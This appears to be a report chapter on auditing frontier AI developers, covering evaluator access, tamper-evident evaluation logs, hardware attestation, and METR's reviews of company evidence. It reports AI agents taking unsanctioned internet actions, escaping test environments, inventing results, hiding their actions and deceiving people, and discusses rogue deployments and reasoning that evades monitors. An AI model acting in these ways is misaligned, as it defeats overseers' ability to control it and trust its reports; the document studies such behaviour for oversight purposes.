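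Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to see a model's activations and unedited reasoning, and to use versions with weaker safeguards. It also wants them to be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further, because this can bring out behaviour that safety training has suppressed. Anthropic has suppressed internal signals that some models produce when they recognise a test, to make the test seem real, and Apollo Research thinks outsiders should be able to do the same. In general, it thinks outside evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it.

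This rule would help an evaluator of deception, and the evidence for it is good where a claim concerns a model's hidden intentions. The rule matters less for other claims. For example, an auditor cannot tell from activations whether two executives approved a release. Apollo Research's minimum list does not include the weights, which are the asset developers most want to protect.

### Why developers limit access

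A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without the developer's filters. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this case to illustrate accidental exposure. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

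Some forms of theft are possible without the weights. An evaluator who can only send prompts could save many answers and use them to train an imitation, a method called distillation. Details of the training data and methods would help a rival build a similar model from scratch. An audit firm that works for several developers might also unintentionally pass secrets between them.

Transcripts and answer keys from a biology test may contain dangerous instructions. Privacy law may restrict access to training data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain files.

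Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that their real-world examples don't necessarily involve outside evaluators. Their comparison of different kinds of access is more useful. They consider the ability to alter a model's internals the most dangerous. They rate ordinary prompting and access to evaluation data and results as the lowest risk overall, although they consider the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data high.

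The risk of model theft gives developers good reason to keep weights on their own machines, but it does not justify withholding the minutes of a release meeting. A company would need another reason to withhold those, such as the legal advice they contain. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors report any denial of access and draw an adverse inference if the company has no adequate justification.

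### Sharing records securely

Auditors can see sensitive records without keeping copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work in the company's offices, or on laptops that the company supplies and monitors. Another option is a "clean room", an isolated environment in which firms planning a merger let a few people study confidential files. The company can also divide the most sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it.

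Hurel and colleagues sort such protections into technical, procedural and contractual controls, and say whether the developer or both sides should be responsible for each. To prevent model theft, for example, the developer would provide a system that blocks file exports. Both sides would arrange security screening, and their contract would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Passwords would expire automatically so that nobody kept access after the work ended.

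Newer methods would let an auditor check a fact without seeing the data behind it. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, can run a confidential test on a confidential model without showing either side the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the trials covered only small systems not in public use. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. These still need too much computing power to be practical on a large scale.

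The two papers conflict over whether developers may watch the tests. Hurel and colleagues want developers to look for suspicious patterns in evaluators' prompts, which could reveal an attempt at distillation. Brundage and colleagues want to stop developers from observing the tests, because a developer that has seen the questions could prepare its next model for them. An independent body could keep the logs and release them only if someone suspected a breach, but the developer might then discover distillation too late to stop it.

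### When a finding lapses

Even an auditor with all the access she wants can reach a conclusion that soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should be considered valid only while its assumptions remain true.

Suppose an auditor tests a model in March, with a strict filter and without the ability to run programs, and finds that it gives hackers no serious help. In May the developer lets the model run programs but leaves its weights unchanged. The model can now try out an attack, see why it failed and correct it. The March finding is still true of the system the auditor tested, but customers no longer use that system, so under the proposed rule the finding lapses until she has examined the new one.

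The auditor has to state which model version, safeguard settings and method of release her finding depends on, and which changes would require a new review. She might examine the company's governance once or twice a year and review its decisions after each major release or serious incident. Filters and other settings can change at any time, so she would need software to monitor them continuously. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, by contrast, covers only a period that has already ended.

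There is no agreement on how large a change should invalidate a finding. If every small adjustment counted, auditors would never finish, but if only a new model counted, the developer in the example could avoid a review when it added the ability to run programs. Auditors may also fail to notice a change. Some new techniques may detect altered weights by sending a model prompts and studying its answers, but according to Brundage and colleagues, there has been little research on whether they would detect a new filter or new standing instructions to the model. Until they can, outside auditors have to rely on the developer to report such changes, or on a log that the developer cannot alter without leaving a trace.

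## Evaluation and red-team logs: what they record and how to show they are unaltered

To check a test afterwards, an outsider needs a log that the testing software wrote while the test ran. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes one for every task, even if the task crashes or someone stops it halfway.

### What an Inspect log contains

UK AISI's *Log Files* explains how the logs work, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* defines each field. In Inspect, a "sample" is a single test question, not the sample of records that an auditor draws. The table groups the main fields by their use to an auditor.

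| Part of the log | What it records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the run finished, crashed or stopped early | Whether staff reported a partial run as a full one |
| Specification | Model, questions, tools, limits and version of the code | Whether the test matches its published description |
| Samples | Each question, the conversation, the tool calls and the score | Whether the score follows from what the model did |
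| Results | Averages, and the number of questions planned and completed | Whether the published figure matches the individual scores |
| Errors and limits | Crashes, retries, and questions cut off by a time or length limit | Whether the model failed or the test did |
| Times and usage | Start, finish and amount of text processed | Whether the test came before the release, and whether computing records agree |
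| Edits | Later changes to scores and labels, with a name and usually a reason | Whether anyone revised the result afterwards |

A log marked "success" shows only that the run finished. The model may still have done badly or not had a fair attempt at every question. After a crash, staff can recover the log and record that they ended the unfinished questions themselves, and the recovered log may then be marked "success". An auditor can still find those questions, but only by checking the log question by question.

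### One question from prompt to score

MLflow, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, gives a simple example of an Inspect task. The question is "Use the calculator to compute 47 * 89" and the target, or correct answer, is 4183.

Inspect sends the question to the model with a description of the calculator. The model returns a request to run the calculator on 47 * 89. Inspect runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then generates its answer. A program called a scorer compares that answer with the target. Inspect then records the average score for all the questions in the results. The log holds each step in order.

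Suppose a model with access to a calculator gets an arithmetic question wrong. If the transcript contains no calculator call, the model probably attempted the calculation without the tool and made a mistake. If it contains a call that ended in an error, the calculator was broken, and we learn little about the model from the wrong answer. The score is the same in both cases, so only the transcript lets a reader tell them apart.

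A hacking test has the same structure but may involve hundreds of commands. UK AISI analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from recent testing exercises and describes each as equivalent to dozens of pages. Nobody can read that much text closely, so evaluators use language models to scan the transcripts for particular behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to compare the scanner's findings with human judgements on a representative sample.

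The transcript is Inspect's own record of the conversation. By default, Inspect keeps the raw data it exchanged with the model's servers only for the first few calls and for calls that failed. Since October 2026 it has also logged the reference numbers that several large providers give to each request. These numbers could be useful when an outside evaluator tests a developer's model, because the developer and the evaluator then hold separate records of the same calls, whereas a developer testing its own model controls both.

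### Changes and faults in the log

Staff sometimes have good reason to change a log, for example if the scorer rejected a correct answer. Inspect's editing function keeps the original score and adds the new one, with the editor's name and a reason. Inspect also keeps a run's original labels, so if somebody relabelled a "final test" as "debugging" after a bad score, the first label would still be there.

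This works well for honest staff. But anyone who can write to the file can replace a score with a short script that bypasses the editing function, and the function records whatever name the editor types. In a warning about malicious code, AISI tells people who open logs from others that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". This applies equally to logs used as evidence.

Logs can also be wrong by accident. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists faults that its programmers corrected in October. A logged message could change if an agent edited it later in the run. One function for reading logs left out some questions, and some damaged logs looked empty instead of producing an error. Agents' commands could also bypass the transcript. An auditor should therefore check the software versions listed in a log to see which version of Inspect produced it, and find out whether a later correction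 affects it.

### What a repeat run needs

To repeat a test, a checker needs the exact questions, the instructions given to the model, the tools, the time and length limits, and the scorer. The checker also needs the model's settings, such as its reasoning effort and its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Inspect records all of these, including changes staff made during the run, and can export them as a file for running the same test again.

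The log identifies the test code by its commit, a reference to one saved version. If the code had uncommitted changes when the test ran, a field called "dirty" records that there were changes but not what they were. A checker who runs the saved version may then run a slightly different test. Such a log is weak support for a release decision unless somebody kept the altered code.

The model's name may not be enough either. The International Network points out that providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save memory. It asks evaluators to record the provider, the model version, whether safeguards were on, and which settings they tried and discarded. Without the discarded settings, a checker can repeat the final test but can't tell whether the team chose its settings because they gave the lowest score.

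Repeating an evaluation with identical settings may give a different result. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, partly because providers process many users' requests together, which can affect the output. Websites used in a test may change, and if a second model grades the answers, its grading can vary too.

Chance alone can produce a large gap between the original result and a repeat. In the running example, a model broke into three of twenty practice networks. If its true chance of success is 15% at each network, independently of the others, a repeat would give one to five successes about 89% of the time. A checker who gets five would not by itself show that the developer made an error. She needs to run each task several times before she can conclude much from a difference.

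Published results seldom include the settings needed for any of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results, most of them not specifically about safety. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Readers can rarely compare sources instead, because 98.2% of the pairings of model and test were each reported by only one party.

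Several groups have proposed reporting standards to fix this, including STREAM. Reuel and colleagues classify STREAM as partly covering what a report should contain, but not the format of the underlying run data. Inspect defines a detailed log but lets the developer decide how much of it to publish. An audit would need both a reporting standard and a log format.

### The log evidence AISI asks for

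*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out AISI's rules for adding a test to its collection on autonomous AI. The document is undated but comes from when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Contributors must build the test in Inspect and submit a log in which a leading model or a person completes at least one question. If the test has distinct categories, they should supply one such log for each. They must also run the test on a leading model and check the logs by hand for faults that could make a model look weaker than it is.

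A completed question is useful evidence because it shows that the question can be solved, and even a capable model will score zero on an impossible task. If nobody has broken into a practice network, a developer cannot use a model's failure there to show that the model is safe. The rule is limited, though, because one success in a category of ten leaves nine questions that might be broken.

Black and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that an agent's decisions be easy to follow in the log. That is reasonable for a standard meant to keep out faulty tests, but an auditor checking a safety claim would need more, including the logs of every run behind the published score.

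### What AISI counted in 122 runs

UK AISI had to rely on its own logs after an incident in July 2026. It had been testing seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access allowed and the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. Its reviewers examined all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report*.

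| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI published most of these figures, and the rest follow by subtraction. Because the reviewers read every run, they could report a rate instead of describing one alarming run. About 8% of all runs, and about 21% of runs with Mythos 5, contained an unsanctioned action.

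The rates are hard to interpret. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so counting actions makes the behaviour seem more widespread than counting runs does. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents used material that another had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. To compare Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader would need to know how many of each model's runs had that mistake.

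The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team found the problem on 28 July when it noticed unusual network traffic; nobody had found it by reading the logs. AISI later used the logs to reconstruct what had happened, but it had no system monitoring the test as it ran. It has since said that it will introduce one.

### Why red-team logs are harder

Inspect can keep a good record because software sends the prompts. In red-teaming, a person may spend an afternoon trying different approaches by hand in a chat window, then write down the attempt that worked and forget to record the many that failed.

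Failed attacks are the evidence for a claim that a safeguard held. An auditor who sees only the successful attacks cannot tell whether one attempt in ten succeeded or one in ten thousand. Leaving out the successful attacks is worse, because it would make a weak safeguard look strong.

The number of attempts is still a poor measure of effort. Suppose a developer reports that 40 people spent 2,000 hours attacking a filter and that none succeeded. Three specialists may have worked 500 hours each while the other 37 people shared the remaining 500, or 40 non-specialists may have worked 50 hours each. The first team would probably test the filter harder, but the published totals would be the same.

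The definition of success matters as much as the hours. If a tester had to get full answers to all ten forbidden questions, someone who got nine would count as a failure. That rule may suit a particular threat, but a reader who sees only "none succeeded" will assume the filter blocked everything. A developer that pays only for complete successes also gives testers little reason to report partial ones. The log should therefore record the rule, who applied it and how close the best attempts came.

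Developers can't simply publish such a log, since it would help attackers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, except for dangerous test material and what they learn about defeating safeguards. UK AISI summarises this argument in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post about the International Network's work. Withholding these details protects the public, but readers then have to trust someone who has seen the log.

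A developer may hire several contractors, each with its own forms, accounts and definition of an attempt. The developer may receive only a summary from each, and a contractor may delete its notes when the contract ends, so an auditor would have to ask for the originals before then.

An auditor can partly reconstruct attempts missing from the red-team log by using the developer's servers, which handle every message sent to the model. If she has a list of the testers' accounts, she can compare the number of conversations on the servers with the number in the log. The servers do not record what a tester was trying to achieve, and she will miss any testing from an unlisted account. Even so, this comparison would often show that a log of 200 attempts covers a small part of the work.

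### Hashes and chains

An auditor who has a log needs to know that nobody has changed it. A calculation called a hash solves much of this problem. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte value. The same file always gives the same value, but changing one letter in a thousand-page transcript gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same value as the first.

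Suppose a developer gives an auditor the hash of a transcript on the day of the test, and the transcript itself six months later. The auditor calculates the hash herself, and if the two values match, the transcript has not changed since the test. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents of a long transcript, so the developer can share the hash immediately even if the transcript is dangerous or secret.

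A log with many entries can link them in a chain. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

hash of entry 501 = H(contents of entry 501, hash of entry 500)

H is the hash calculation. If an employee alters entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 501. The employee can update that value, but this changes the hash of entry 501, so every later entry has to be rewritten too. Removing or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

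An employee who controls the whole file can do that rewriting in seconds, so a chain is useful only if someone he doesn't control holds a later hash. If the auditor received the hash of entry 900 in March, the employee cannot change entry 500 in June without her finding out. He could still change entry 950 undetected, so the developer has to send her new hashes often.

### Proving that one transcript belongs to a large set

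The auditor may have to work through thousands of entries in a simple chain to check one. A Merkle tree lets her check a single entry with very little data.

Take four transcripts, A, B, C and D, with hashes a, b, c and d. The developer combines these in pairs until one value, called the root, remains:

ab = H(a, b)

cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)

The developer gives the auditor the root. When she later asks for transcript C, the developer sends it with the hashes d and ab, so she doesn't need to see A, B or D. She hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the root, C was in the original set and has not changed.

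Doubling the number of transcripts in the set adds one hash to the proof that a transcript belongs to it. The proof needs three hashes for eight transcripts, four for sixteen, and 20 for about a million (2^20, or 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

Merkle trees already work on a large scale in *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for AI agents, notes that the system now protects billions of certificates.

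The main benefit for an AI audit is that if the developer hands over the root before the auditor chooses which transcripts to inspect, it cannot then alter the ones she picks. The developer also doesn't have to show her the rest, which makes it easier to share part of a hazardous red-team log.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that combines chains and trees to record what AI agents do. Each entry includes the action the agent proposed, any rule that software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. The prototype took a median of about 48 millionths of a second per entry and added 512 bytes, so time and storage are no reason for a developer to leave its logs unprotected. In tests on artificial data, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms.

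Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 for 100,000 entries. This makes sense when two companies are in dispute and have not agreed on anyone neutral to hold the roots. For an internal audit, they accept that chained entries on storage that nobody can overwrite are enough. A public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor, as they would have in most AI safety audits.

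For safety work, the prototype would need to log the model's written reasoning, which it leaves out by design, partly to protect privacy and intellectual property. A safety auditor would want that reasoning because it can show that a model recognised it was being tested.

A root also does not ensure that the records will be available. If the developer loses a transcript or refuses to hand it over, the auditor can prove that it existed but not what it contained. The contract between them must specify how long the developer will keep the files and when it must disclose them.

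### A processor that signs the result

A hash can show that a transcript has not changed, but not that the stated model produced it. Hardware attestation can help establish which model did. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest design for using it in safety tests. It addresses the case where the developer will not show anyone the model's weights and the auditor will not show the developer the questions.

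The test runs in a secure enclave, which even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor hashes the program in the enclave and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. The developer and the auditor both check the signature to confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted test.

The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score. The processor signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

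Customers could later use the model in an enclave too. The enclave would check the model's hash against the one in the audit statement and run the model only if the two match. This would close one gap in a normal evidence trail, which is that the company could test one version and release another.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It worked, but the enclave processed only 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. According to the paper's price table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

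They expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with GPUs that have built-in enclaves. When they wrote, though, an enclave could not span several of these GPUs, and the largest models need many.

The memory limits matter more for safety than the cost does, because the model had to be compressed to fit into the enclave. The compressed copy got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, while the full model got 58.9%. The processor can prove that the copy came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. If a developer tested a compressed copy for hacking ability, the signed score might understate the full model's ability.

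The auditor must also trust the company that made the processor, which in this trial was Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers, so that anyone faking a result would have to break all of it. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the questions.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines an enclave with a Merkle log for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. An outsider could check that the signature is genuine, that the agency used the approved model and instructions, that nobody changed the output, that the assessed application was the one submitted, and that a trusted clock dated the result before any dispute began. The same five checks would work for a safety test, with the released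 model in place of the application.

Zero-knowledge proofs could do some of this without special hardware. The developer would publish the hash of its model and then a mathematical proof that this model gave certain answers. The auditor would not have to trust a chip maker, but Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

### What the proofs leave open

The developer that started twenty-six runs on its practice networks and reported twenty could hash those twenty transcripts, build a tree and send the auditor the root the same afternoon. Every proof would be correct, but the other six runs would stay hidden. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design, which protects only the entries that reach the recorder.

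Automatic cleanup can unintentionally have the same effect. When Inspect retries a set of tests, it deletes the logs of earlier interrupted attempts unless the team has turned this cleanup off. A team that keeps the default setting could lose the runs an auditor would most want to see.

Auditors therefore still need a second source, such as computing records. They can also ask for the evaluation plan. The International Network recommends that evaluators write down their planned experiments and draft the report of results before they start work on a new model. If the developer gives auditors a hash of that plan, they can later ask for a log of every run in it. Auditors could still miss extra runs, but the developer could no longer leave out a planned one without explanation.

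A hash chain can show that a log entry has not been changed, but not that it was true when written. If a tester writes "blocked" beside an attack that worked, the entry will still pass verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that once an intruder controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can guarantee that new entries are true. An enclave reduces this risk for automated tests, but it cannot check whether what a contractor enters in a form is true.

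These methods also cannot improve a bad test. Suppose the enclave runs all twenty hacking tasks and the model scores three. The processor signs that score even if the software on the practice networks was faulty or the model had too little time. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave releases only the score, so an auditor would have no transcripts in which to find the fault. She would have to inspect the test before it entered the enclave, with help from someone who knows how to break into a network.

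## METR's 2026 review of four developers' internal evidence

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to show METR some of their internal evidence. METR used it to write the *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Companies can use new models internally before releasing them, so a test timed to a model's release may come too late. METR therefore assessed each company as a whole over a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March. METR (2025) had planned to repeat such assessments regularly and combine them into industry-wide reports.

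### How METR gathered the evidence

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast each company was progressing.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report from the material that remained. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. The companies had no right to block the public report, although under earlier arrangements METR had needed a company's approval for certain evaluation reports.

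METR let any participating company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

### What the findings depend on

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence for the main findings. The table sorts it by where it came from.

| Finding | METR's own tests | Evidence from the companies | Public evidence |
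|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check | Benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff used agents | Performance in real use |
| Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to | Cheating during METR's tests | Incidents reported privately, company red-teaming, and the incentives that training created | Incidents in system cards |
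| The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work | Scores on four benchmarks without reasoning | Facts about the models' design, and statements about training | None listed |
| Monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality | A three-week exercise at Anthropic | Descriptions of monitoring systems | None listed |

The *Progress Report* does not separate documents that METR inspected from answers that staff gave. "Information from the companies" could mean either.

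The first finding depends least on what the companies told METR, because METR could watch agents complete tasks that would take a person weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR still needed each company to supply its most capable model, since a company that withheld it would have made its agents look weaker than they were.

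The evidence on harmful behaviour is harder to assess. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents show that such behaviour happens, but its rate can't be calculated because nobody published the number of agent runs they came from.

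METR also reported that it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. That finding depends on a complete list of incidents, part of which the companies supplied. A company might have left out an incident, or its monitoring might have missed one. METR's summary mentions no second source for checking the list, such as the deployment log in the payroll example.

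The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The *Progress Report* lists only their statements as evidence for this item in the table, not the training records that could confirm them. A model trained to write tidy, harmless-looking reasoning might stop revealing what it was really doing, and a monitor that read the reasoning would then miss the problem. METR had some independent support for the wider finding, because it could measure how much worse the models performed without written reasoning.

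METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from a company that was actively looking, or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

### What readers can compare

All four companies gave METR the same broad kinds of evidence for the same month, so METR could make statements that applied to all of them. For instance, it found that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down.

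Readers cannot use the report to rank the companies. METR tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety, and let them anonymise facts about themselves. The *Progress Report* describes the monitoring systems as variable in quality without naming the weakest, which is of little help to a customer choosing between two developers.

The evidence was also uneven, because METR ran its monitoring exercise only at Anthropic, where an employee had proposed it separately from the risk assessment. A METR researcher with access to internal systems stood in for a misbehaving model and found weaknesses in the monitoring. METR did not test the other developers' monitoring in the same way, so the results don't show that Anthropic's was worse. The exercise also did not show that current models could exploit the weaknesses. METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher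 almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

### The redaction summary statement

Near the start of the report, METR states in a one-sentence "redaction summary statement" that the companies removed no information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Suppose a company described ten failures of its monitoring system and then asked METR to remove three. If METR thought the other seven made the same point, it could still print the statement without qualification. A reader can infer that METR had seen the three and did not think them important to its conclusions, but not that the company removed nothing. METR says companies did remove a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. The statement also would not cover an eleventh failure that the company had never shown METR.

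METR also acknowledges that deciding which redactions mattered was subjective. METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected its judgement, including how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and a group that wanted to flatter the companies would be unlikely to have published all this. But the statement is METR's opinion about material nobody else can see.

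Such statements are most informative when unfavourable. In a separate study published in November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

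Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but the 80% figure is still weaker public evidence than a finding whose supporting details METR could publish.

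### Judging a developer's argument

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR built its own case from evidence it had gathered. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, which argue that the risk from the company's models is low. In these reviews, METR starts from Anthropic's argument and checks whether the evidence supports it.

The best documented example is the May 2026 review that criticised Anthropic's staff survey. It concerned the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic reasoned that the model was not close to automating AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it considered the risk low in them too.

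Anthropic could not establish the first step with its usual tests, because its models already scored near the top of most of them. It relied mainly on the survey, which 16 employees answered. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the non-public material METR saw, including the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers, some results of monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and an internal review of the Risk Report. From an earlier review, METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

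The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have chosen the same answer, so even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not show that the chance was very low.

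Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer from the rest, and Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic said that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

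METR was concerned that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation with the company. It had no reason to think that the pressure was strong, but it saw only summaries of these conversations. The follow-up could also correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody would have contacted an employee who misread the question and ticked the reassuring box.

METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had not explained why automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in a field such as biology. METR thought this was probably true but lacked the expertise to investigate it deeply. Ruling out full automation was also not enough, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research.

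Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Based only on the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic could not yet draw on months of public use when it decided to release the model.

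METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, then published two versions of the review in May. The original criticises the Risk Report as METR received it. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscounted answer and one smaller point, and has no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR recommends the original, and published both so that readers can see what changed because of the review.

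Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions only.

### Two reviews of the August Risk Report

METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with very different access for each. The first review, published in October, covered the risk that models would pursue harmful aims of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers had only the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic again had a veto.

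About two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This time it had a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which AI would let the company make two years of progress in one. Anthropic had said it did not believe they had crossed it.

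According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who read only the public version could not have discovered this.

### Reviewing a test without repeating it

OpenAI has used outsiders more narrowly. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outsiders run their own tests, from methodology reviews, in which they assess how OpenAI ran a test and interpreted the results.

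Its example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and train further. To find out whether a malicious user could train the model to a dangerous level of ability in biology or hacking, OpenAI's staff tried to do so themselves and measured the result. Few organisations outside the large developers have the computing power and expertise to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors, including METR, to examine its work.

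Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the test runs and details of the training method. The assessors recommended improvements, and OpenAI changed the final training process as a result. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. An auditor can use this record to see where the assessors and OpenAI disagreed and to judge whether OpenAI's reasons were good.

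The timing also helped the gpt-oss assessors, who could improve the experiment before OpenAI finished it. A specialist might notice, for example, that the team had trained the model too briefly to bring out its full ability. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, it could correct the description of a survey but not the survey itself, which Anthropic had already completed.

But assessors cannot confirm from a methodology review that the experiment produced the reported score, or that the developer shared every run. To check the score, they would have to repeat part of the experiment, perhaps on a smaller scale.

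OpenAI's published contract excerpts also require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and to treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It offers to pay assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

### Breadth and reliance on the companies' answers

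METR covered four companies, so it could show that agents' deception and overreach were not limited to one developer, which a much deeper study of Anthropic alone could not have done. The drawback of this breadth was that METR accepted many answers without verifying them, as an auditor does at the lowest of the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues.

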